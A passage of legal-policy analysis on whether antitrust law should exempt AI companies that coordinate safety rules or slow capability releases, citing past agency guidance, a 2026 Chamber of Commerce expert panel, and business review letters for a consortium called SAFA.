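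The agencies have issued guidance on particular dangers before. The law firm Pillsbury cites their joint statement on cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2014 they announced that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Enough doubt remained that Congress passed the 2015 law 20 months later. Supporters of an AI exemption see this as proof that guidance is not enough. But like the guidance, the law protects the exchange of information, so it is weak precedent for exempting companies that write rules for their competitors.

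The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of experts in November how the law should treat competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The most common answer was to reject a formal exemption but welcome agency guidance. One expert thought that a standards body could address safety concerns within existing law. Another objected that weighing safety against lost competition might conflict with *National Society of Professional Engineers*, and preferred guidance partly because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a statute. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published no vote count, so the results are a poor measure of opinion among antitrust lawyers. They are still relevant because the question concerned slowdowns, which need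 an exemption much more than standards do.

Several of the experts suggested business review letters, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies. For SAFA's founders, a letter could answer questions that none of the three proposals addresses, such as whether three companies may hold all the votes and whether the founders may agree to hire only SAFA-approved auditors.
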